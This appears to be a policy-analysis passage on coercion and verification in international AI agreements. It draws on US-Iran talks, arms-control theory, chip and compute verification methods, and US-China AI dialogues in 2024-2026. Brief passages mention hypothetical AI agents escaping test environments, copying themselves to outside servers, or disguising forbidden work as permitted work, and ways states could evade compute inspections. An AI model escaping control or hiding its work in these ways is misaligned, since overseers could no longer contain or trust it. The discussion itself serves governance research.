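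Negotiators met again in February 2026, while an American fleet gathered in the region. Washington wanted Iran to dismantle the three sites permanently and hand over its enriched uranium, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Trump also wanted limits on missiles and on support for armed groups, as KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reports. Tehran refused to discuss either. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called enrichment a matter of independence and dignity, according to The National's *Araghchi insists Iran's right to nuclear enrichment is non-negotiable* (2026).

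On 26 February, Oman's foreign minister announced significant progress and said technical talks would follow the next week. The United States and Israel attacked two days later and killed Khamenei. This was the second time in nine months that an attack came between rounds of talks. In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Pauly said the administration seemed not to have learned the lessons of 2015 about assurance.

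A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum on 18 June, which gave the United States and Iran 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. They missed that deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's account of the draft in *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, later said that fighting had resumed within 15 days.

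The reported US position on enrichment changed considerably over this period. Most of the dates below come from *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026).

| Date | What Washington reportedly wanted |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | No enrichment |
| February 2026 | No enrichment, permanently, with a possible exception for a medical reactor |
| May 2026 | A 20-year suspension with a "real" guarantee |
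| Early November 2026 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, with Iran diluting its 60% uranium |
| 21 November 2026 | Written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment |

If the early November report was accurate, Washington had briefly dropped the demand that Iran found least acceptable, and the talks still stalled. This is weak evidence that the missing assurance was the real obstacle, because the last two positions contradict each other and both come from unnamed sources speaking to the same Saudi channel. The two sides also still disagreed about whether Iran's enriched uranium could leave the country.

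The order of steps Iran proposed shows its distrust more clearly. The Russian magazine Profile reported in November that Iran wanted Washington to meet seven conditions first, including lifting its naval blockade, ending oil sanctions and releasing at least $12 billion in frozen assets. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz a day later, or perhaps within two hours, and start nuclear talks. A government that trusted Washington would have less reason to care who moved first. In an interview reported by ETV Bharat, Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later.

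There is also a good case that the demand was simply too large. *What good is a nuclear threshold capability* (2026) argues that as Iran's other forces weakened in 2024, its leaders probably came to see their ability to build a bomb as more important to their security, and also as something that might invite an attack. Accepting "zero enrichment" would therefore have been a larger concession for Iran in 2025 than a few years earlier.

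Supporters of pressure can point to 2003, when Iran scaled back its weapons work after the United States invaded Iraq, even though nobody had tried to reassure Iran. Pauly accepts that severe threats caused this, but adds that Iran made only partial concessions and moved some of the work underground.

Both problems were serious in 2025 and 2026. The demand for zero enrichment went beyond the limits Iran had accepted in 2015, and the demands about missiles and armed groups meant that a nuclear concession might not end the pressure. Israel could also attack on its own, so an American promise alone might not have been enough. *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*, from Israel National News, reports that by late November Trump was talking publicly about which nuclear site he would hit next.

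### Rivals of similar strength

In all four cases, the target could do little to punish the United States for breaking its word. Pauly expects promises to be more believable between equals, because either side can retaliate if the other cheats. Suppose China limited its AI training in return for looser American controls on chip exports. If Washington restored the controls, China could resume training, though this protection would last only as long as the concession was reversible. Gaddafi had nothing comparable to take back in 2011.

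Threats, however, are less believable between equals. In the earlier calculation, if a rival saw only a 10% chance of attack after refusing, complying would spare it at most 10 in expected harm, even if the promise were certain to be kept. It would still refuse a demand that meant a loss of 55. A nuclear war would harm it by far more than 100, but the threat of one would also be harder to believe. I therefore expect the size of a demand to matter more when one AI power threatens another, and assurances to matter more when they try to trade concessions.

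States of equal strength also face the problem of one penalty being tied to several demands. The United States restricts Chinese technology companies for several reasons, including their military ties and China's treatment of the Uyghurs. If the Chinese government accepted limits on AI, it might expect the same companies to remain restricted for another reason. Washington could reduce this worry by saying in advance which export controls it would lift after each step, although Congress might impose new ones.

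The four cases are a closer guide to what would happen if a great power told a small state to shut down data centres on its territory. They would also become more relevant to the United States and China if either country gained a decisive lead, because the other could no longer punish it for breaking a promise.

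## How the breadth of a demand changes what must be verified

A state that agrees to limit its AI work also has to prove that it has done so. But inspectors who visit a data centre to check what the state is training could also learn how to steal its models or where to aim a missile. A government might therefore accept a limit but refuse the inspections.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors checking for compliance would learn too much about other things. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, which would cost far less than an arms race.

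On this account, inspections must make cheating too risky to be worth trying, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

The requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state gets a reward worth 40 for complying, such as relief from sanctions. A secret weapons programme would cost it 2 and have a 20% chance of quickly producing a weapon worth 100, so cheating would gain it 18 on average. It would lose the reward if the programme succeeded, because everyone would then know about the weapon, or if inspectors noticed the programme first. Inspectors would need about a 31% chance of noticing for the expected loss to match the expected gain. If the programme had a 40% chance of quick success, they would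 need about a 92% chance.

Suppose that inspections with more than a 60% chance of catching a cheat would also reveal enough about the state's defences to make attacking it attractive. The two sides could agree to limit the slower programme, using inspections with a 31% to 60% chance of catching a cheat, but not the faster one, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid his weapons programmes, but that office also protected his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Senior American officials thought the obstruction showed that Iraq had weapons to hide.

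Pauly's explanation is that Saddam expected punishment whether or not he cooperated. Inspections could also have made that punishment more effective. But Saddam let inspectors back in when he was threatened with invasion in 2002, so a government may still accept dangerous inspections if refusing looks worse.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off by asking to see less. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The eventual treaty kept a strict limit on missiles but allowed much narrower inspections, including a sensor outside a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted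 one.

Politics also mattered in that case, because Soviet leaders had come to believe that their generals wanted secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can prompt rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A government might therefore accept an inspection proposal that its predecessor would have rejected.

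### Weapons that look like civilian products

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. The first affects how closely inspectors have to look, and the second affects how many unrelated secrets they might see.

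| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: limits with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: close inspection, but few unrelated secrets at risk | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show why agreement is difficult there. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, so the superpowers couldn't verify a ban from a distance. Inspectors could have examined the spacecraft before launch, but the Reagan administration thought this would expose too much about American military and commercial satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

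Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. An army and a bank can use the same model, and inspectors who studied it closely enough to tell which use it served might also learn how both organizations work. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what others do with AI instead of what they build, although states would then discover a violation only after it had done some harm.

This prediction extends their theory to a technology outside their 24 cases, and it may be too pessimistic about broad demands. If a limit covered all large training runs, civilian and military, inspectors would only have to establish the size of each run, without determining which kind it was. Inspections would still put the secrets inside the data centres at risk.

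Three possible demands, in order of breadth, show how the problem changes:

| Demand | What inspectors would examine | Secrets at risk | What a state could hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch | Launch procedures and command software | How launch orders travel, and how to block them | An automatic mode that it could switch on later |
| Cap the size of training runs | Chips, data centres and records of computation | Models, training methods, customers' data and military work | Undeclared chips, or a large run split into small ones |
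| Ban research towards superintelligence | Everything needed for a cap, plus researchers and their work | Trade secrets and classified research | Small experiments, new ideas and copies of old models |

### Nuclear launch: a narrow promise that inspectors can't check

Most governments would give up very little by agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, but this demand might be the hardest of the three to verify by inspection. Command software is among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets. A rival that understood it might find a way to prevent retaliation, which would make a first strike more attractive. Even with full access, inspectors could prove little, because programmers could add an automatic mode the day after the inspection.

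A demand that humans control nuclear launches may need little verification. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that gains little from cheating needs little monitoring. Most leaders have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. The main exception would be a state that feared an attack might kill its leaders before they could respond. It might want an automatic retaliation system as insurance, and without inspections, its promise not to use one would do little to reassure its rivals.

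A government that wants the promise should therefore probably ask for it without inspections, because they would turn a small demand into a very large one. The two sides could instead compare launch procedures in general terms, or explain how officers take part in exercises. This would be weak evidence of compliance, but it would reveal much less than inspections would.

### How inspectors could check a cap on training

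Researchers have studied a cap on training runs more closely than any other demand. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start with finding the chips, because a state can't do a large run without them. Governments would declare the chips they have, inspectors would visit data centres to count them, and cameras would show whether anyone moved them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart think that this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, and that the visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

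A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a chip that replies through optical fibre within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on another device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such timing checks as "not invasive". Asking a buyer to return randomly chosen chips at short notice would be harder to fake but more of a nuisance. Neither method is yet part of export enforcement, whereas video inspections of data centres are fairly well established.

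*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", but points out that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Even so, of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which one party can request if it suspects a particular site. Only four include monitoring built into the chips.

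Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. One way to find out is to check a sample of their work:

1. The data centre keeps a record of what its chips compute and saves copies of each model during training.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random and run those computations again in a data centre that both sides trust.
3. They compare the results with the saved copies.
4. They add up the chip time in the record and compare it with the time available.

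Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and verified records account for 7 million of these. If a banned run would need 5 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 would be far too few. But 25 data centres that each hid 200,000 could complete the run together if they could divide the work efficiently. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

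Sampling also requires a data centre where neither side can steal the other's models, and building one would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing took place, but lists several unsolved problems, including how to recognise code and data that a cheat has designed to pass the checks.

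Some methods would reveal less. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups, perhaps of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between the data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to monitor each chip.

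A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip that could report on the chip's work or block work that breaks the rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Getting rivals to trust it may be harder. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could make its own processor for the device, which would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed.

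Factories making these devices would need checks too. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors closely examined one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device if there were 1,000 bad ones, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. That inspection rate might be enough to deter a state from planning a huge secret training run, but a thief might need only one bad device to copy a powerful model.

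If hardware can block forbidden work, a state might also worry that its rival could use it to switch off permitted work during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Without some such protection, a state might see a demand to install the hardware as a demand for the power to shut down its AI work.

The remaining methods rely on people. Intelligence agencies can look for secret data centres without the other side's consent, and inspectors can interview staff. Whistleblower programmes give employees a safe way to report violations, and the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence includes protections for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes ready to use. But nobody knows how well they would work, because a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

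| Method | What could start now | What still needs work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip inventories | Declarations, counting and cameras | Location checks that resist tampering |
| Data-centre inspections | Visits to declared sites | Access to military sites |
| Sampling computation | Small trials | Trusted data centres and ways to detect faked records |
| Hardware guarantees | Limited use of existing security features | Devices that can withstand attacks by a state |
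| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | All three | Evidence of how reliable they are |

Work published in 2026 hasn't changed this picture much. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that monitoring devices still need to advance beyond prototypes. He also thinks that a cap would become less effective over time. Estimates suggest that developers need between 3 and 60 times less computing power each year to reach the same level of capability. Even at the slowest rate, a cap would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years to have the same effect. A demand for a fixed cap would therefore probably lead to further demands, which targets tend to fear.

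Secrecy may be as much of an obstacle as technology. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI companies would have similar worries, and governments would also worry about inspections of chips in military data centres. If those sites were exempt, a rival could reasonably suspect that the banned run was taking place there.

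### A ban on research

A ban on research towards superintelligence would also cover ideas, which can be developed without thousands of chips. A small team might find a more efficient training method using computers that no inspector would notice, and a state could use the method later. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading AI researchers and interviewing them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the field today, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project unnoticed.

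If AI systems did most of the research, interviews would be much less useful, and inspectors would have to know what existing models were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checks on declared chips and on companies' training data. For example, if an agreement limited training on text written by other AI systems, inspectors could test the data for such text. But the paper warns that users, or the models themselves, might disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

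Inspectors would also have to judge what counts as research towards superintelligence. Many improvements that make a model better at medicine or engineering could also make it better at AI research. There is still no agreed test of the harm a model might do, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project broke the agreement.

Even an honest state would find it hard to prove that it had no secret programme. Opening every classified laboratory would expose military research unrelated to AI, but any laboratory it kept closed would leave room for suspicion. Iraq had much the same problem, because keeping inspectors away from sensitive places made it look guilty.

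Proving that a state had deleted a dangerous model would be even harder. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. If a government made deletion a condition for peace, its rival could delete the model and still be unable to prove it.

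### When a complete ban is easier to check

Broader demands seem harder to verify, but sometimes they are easier. If an agreement allows large data centres but caps training, inspectors have to find out what thousands of chips are computing. If it bans large clusters of AI chips, any large cluster is suspect. Inspectors might be able to find one using satellite images, electricity use and chip sales, without reading a company's code.

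Coe and Vaynman give a similar example from between the world wars, when governments couldn't limit military vehicles because factories could quickly switch from making civilian vehicles to making military ones. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check, but it would have badly damaged their economies, which is presumably why nobody agreed to one.

The AI version would have much the same drawback. Barnett suggests that states that couldn't trust any method of monitoring chips might, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would reveal very little about the models, but it would also shut down the hospitals, banks and businesses that relied on them. An easier check could therefore make the demand much larger, and so more likely to fail.

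A complete ban can also make cheating more valuable. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. Similarly, a secret cluster might give a state a much larger advantage if everyone else had stopped training. Inspectors would find each large cluster more easily under a ban, but they could safely miss fewer of them.

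How much a broad ban helps inspectors also depends on what it covers. Large data centres are big physical sites that inspectors can look for, whereas enforcing a ban on a whole field of research would mostly mean tracking people and ideas. A middle course would be to limit the size of all computing clusters outside monitored sites. Businesses could keep using existing models, and an unregistered cluster above the limit would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for.

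### False alarms and the use of force

No inspection system is perfect, so any agreement has to say what happens after an alarm. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 parties have joined an agreement and 10% of them are cheating. (There aren't that many states, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) The checks catch 95% of cheats and wrongly flag 5% of honest parties:

| | Parties | Flagged by the checks |
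| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

About 68% of the alarms are true (95 out of 140). If every alarm triggered an attack, almost a third of the attacks would hit parties that had kept the agreement. If the agreement worked better and only 1% of parties cheated, the same checks would produce about 59 alarms, of which only 16% would be true.

Suppose instead that an alarm leads to consultation and a second check that is just as accurate and makes independent errors. About 90 cheats and two honest parties would fail both checks, so 98% of the remaining accusations would be true. However, the second check would wrongly clear about five cheats. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because the same unusual equipment or missing records might cause errors in both checks.

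An automatic attack would also weaken the reason to comply. If the checks were yearly, an honest party would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, while a persistent cheat would almost certainly be caught. Compliance would therefore reduce the chance of an attack by about 60 percentage points. In the earlier example of the assurance dilemma, where an attack would do 100 units of harm, that reduction would avoid about 60 units of expected harm, only slightly more than the 55 the concession would do. Coe and Vaynman similarly note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely.

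A state that expected a missile strike if it were suspected of a violation would have a further reason to refuse inspections, because a list of its data centres could be used to choose targets. It might also hide some of its chips to protect them from attack, even if it had no intention of breaking the cap. Inspectors who found the hidden chips would have good grounds to suspect cheating, and that suspicion could lead to an attack.

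Consultation also has a serious drawback, because a state that was cheating could use the time to finish its training run or move the model. One solution would be for the accused state to switch off the disputed chips while inspectors investigated. This would stop the run within minutes, and an honest state could turn the chips back on once the inspectors had cleared it.

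## What states have asked of one another on AI so far

Neither the United States nor China is known to have asked the other to cap its training runs or admit inspectors to its data centres. Washington has asked for much less, mainly talks about AI that escapes human control, warnings about accidents, and a promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Beijing has mainly asked the United States to loosen its controls on chip exports. That would be a bigger concession than those Washington has sought, and Washington has granted only a small part of it.

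### Talks in Geneva and a promise in Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American attempt to hold China back.

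The United States had asked only for a conversation, which would have required almost nothing of China, so the size of the request can't explain China's cool response. Chinese officials may have expected the conversation to lead to larger requests, or they may have cared more about chips.

In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise, so the request was reciprocal from the start. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle when they met in Lima that November.

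The Los Angeles Times describes the Lima agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Under the narrower promise, that a person will decide whether to launch, both countries can still use AI to sort warnings of an attack or suggest targets. The United States would have found the broader promise much harder to make, because the Pentagon plans to link nuclear command to systems that use AI.

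Neither government seems to have wanted to let software start a nuclear war, and the Lima agreement didn't require them to admit inspectors or say anything about chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought it had shown that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says it didn't seem particularly interested.

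### One dialogue with two names

Interest returned in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of software. The model alarmed American and Chinese officials, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May.

The first formal AI dialogue under Trump took place in New York that September. According to China's commerce ministry, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of a round of trade talks. This could make it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. China had already suspended nuclear consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

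A few days later, Xi visited Washington, and each government announced the results in its own words. The American version below is from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese version is from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
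| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergency channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, including systems far less capable than people. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording hardly matters for a dialogue but could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or only a system that nobody has built yet.

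The governments also hadn't said which incidents they would report to each other. Experts suggested different thresholds to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a warning if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the channel would be for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese server and did no damage, Washington would have to warn Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

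Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. A modest request to a rival may therefore require new rules at home. Each government would also have to decide how much it could reveal about a failure without showing the other how to cause one.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the next round. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) also reports that he warned neither country to have illusions about their differences. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that both governments had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. It isn't clear whether the meeting went ahead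 or produced anything, so the September agreement to meet isn't yet evidence that the dialogue works.

### Three versions of human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites Xinhua. The next day, Bessent said on American television that the two leaders had reached an agreement about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows that he described it in three ways:

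- Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

Suppose a general orders an offensive, and during the battle a drone picks out a truck and destroys it without human approval. This would break the first rule but not the third. It would break the second only if "major action" meant the single strike rather than the offensive. The first rule would limit weapons that many armed forces want, while the third would require little beyond what generals already do.

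No written statement after the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders may have understood it differently. Khrushchev and Kennedy misunderstood each other even about the number of test ban inspections, which should have been much easier to specify than a rule about autonomy.

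Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he had just told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects mainly to rules that countries besides the United States and China would help to write. In that case, the United States might accept a limit proposed by China that it would refuse from the United Nations.

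### Export controls and the missing demand

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, so China is already under pressure when it receives any American proposal about AI. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

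The controls would be a means of coercion only if China could do something to end them, and no American official seems to have said what that would be. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China can't meet that condition by changing its behaviour, because it depends on how quickly American chips improve.

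The controls therefore seem aimed more at slowing China down than at making it comply with a demand. As they stand, they are a poor bargaining tool, because China can expect the pressure to continue whatever it concedes, as South Africa's leaders expected in the 1980s.

The United States has also both loosened and tightened its policy. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for some advanced chips case by case, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). By November it was closing the overseas route, and another department had ordered civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The timing depended partly on the diplomatic calendar. Trump reportedly delayed tougher limits on chips, and told reporters that he didn't want to "insult China" just before his visit.

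If the United States did offer to lift particular controls in return for particular steps, it would probably relax them only slightly for a small step such as regular incident reports, because it would be giving up part of its lead.

The value of the offer depends on which chips it includes. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can currently buy under licence, because China is trying to develop its own supply. But he thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks as a State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that leading Chinese developers openly complain about a shortage of computing power. Beijing might therefore have very little interest in more H200s but could make a real concession in return for Blackwell chips.

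### Why each side thinks limits would help the other

Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to think so at the Geneva talks, because the United States wanted to discuss restraint in using chips while it was already restricting China's supply of them, and a general slowdown might have made the American lead permanent. Sullivan also thinks the officials found warnings about a loss of control abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy while American companies raced to build more general systems.

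This is an American official's account of what Chinese officials think, and Chinese public statements are milder. In VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi asks for more cooperation on AI and objects to treating too many issues as security matters. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that competition can speed up innovation, but that chip controls and scrutiny of investments may raise costs and fragment supply chains. Neither called American safety proposals a trap, though both described American security policy as a burden on China.

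American sceptics fear almost the reverse, that China wants limits because it is behind. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing would sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obeyed it. Courts and regulators can enforce a treaty against companies in the United States, but Dodge and Hochberg write that the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet behaviour under nuclear agreements.

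Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could catch cheating, because the same model could write a legal brief and help with a phishing attack without any change that an inspector could count. They cite Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model in 2025 to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Around four of the break-ins succeeded, and the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

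The United States and China enforce the law differently, which is a serious concern. American employees can go to journalists or Congress more safely than Chinese employees can, so the United States would probably find it harder to hide a violation. This makes outside verification more important, but it doesn't show that China has already decided to cheat. The spying campaign is evidence that Chinese state-sponsored groups will misuse AI when no agreement forbids it, which is different from breaking an agreement. The Soviet Union's record is also mixed, since it did destroy its intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty.

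Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is stronger against limits on use than against limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips. They say the best way to slow China is to control physical inputs such as the machines that make chips. They acknowledge that those controls leak, but if the United States can track some of these inputs for export control, it could use some of the same information to check an agreement.

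Both suspicions can be reasonable because, as with nuclear warheads, a freeze would favour the country that is ahead, while a common ceiling would favour the one that is behind. If neither side knows which the other has in mind, each may assume the one that is worse for itself. A proposal that began by stating the rule and its effects on each country over several years might therefore arouse less suspicion than a general appeal for restraint.

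Remler also doubts that China is as uninterested in advanced AI as it claims, and thinks its companies are behind because they lack computing power. Some American officials believe that Beijing won easier terms in earlier talks on trade and cybersecurity by presenting itself as the weaker party. If they are right, granting a Chinese request for special treatment could be a mistake. But China is short of advanced chips, partly because of American policy, so such a request might be sincere.

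### Defining the risks before setting limits

One way around these suspicions is to agree on what counts as a serious risk before negotiating any limits. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, made this case in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the November round that drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It proposed three topics:

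1. **Categories of risk.** The two sides would decide what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
2. **Incident reports.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.
3. **Participation.** China would have a full part in discussions about AI, and more countries would have a voice.

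It makes sense to agree on definitions before limits. Suppose the United States and China banned any model that could "escape human control". American officials might apply this to an agent that broke out of a test environment for an hour, while Chinese officials might apply it only to one that nobody could switch off. Each could then accuse the other of breaking the ban because they understood it differently. A definition also gives neither side a lead, so it is less likely than a limit to look like a trap.

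Incident reports could then supply the evidence for later limits. If both countries reported agents that copied themselves to outside servers, for example, they could use those cases to decide how strict a rule should be. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without a record of cases, governments won't learn how the risks develop. It also calls for more than an oral agreement and says that failing to report should have some consequence. This goes further than anything the two governments announced in September.

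Disputes over definitions could delay everything else. AI systems may change faster than officials can agree on how to describe them, and a government that opposed limits could stall by repeatedly asking for clearer terms. One safeguard would be to start reporting the obvious cases, such as an agent that shuts down a hospital, while experts argue about the harder ones.

China's third topic might be harder for Washington to accept. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman says that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with China's talks with the United States alongside it. Trump would probably regard much of that as globalist regulation. The two governments could still agree between themselves on what counts as an incident without settling who should write the rules for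 other countries.

In a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's offer to exchange testing practices is a natural starting point, but exchanging advice is a much smaller concession than accepting a common requirement that could delay a product.

### What the small agreements cost

| Request | Response | What agreeing would cost |
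| --- | --- | --- |
| Discuss runaway AI (United States, May 2024) | Little interest | Almost nothing |
| Loosen chip controls (China, from May 2024) | Some sales under licence, then tighter rules | Part of the American lead |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use (United States, 2024) | Yes | Very little |
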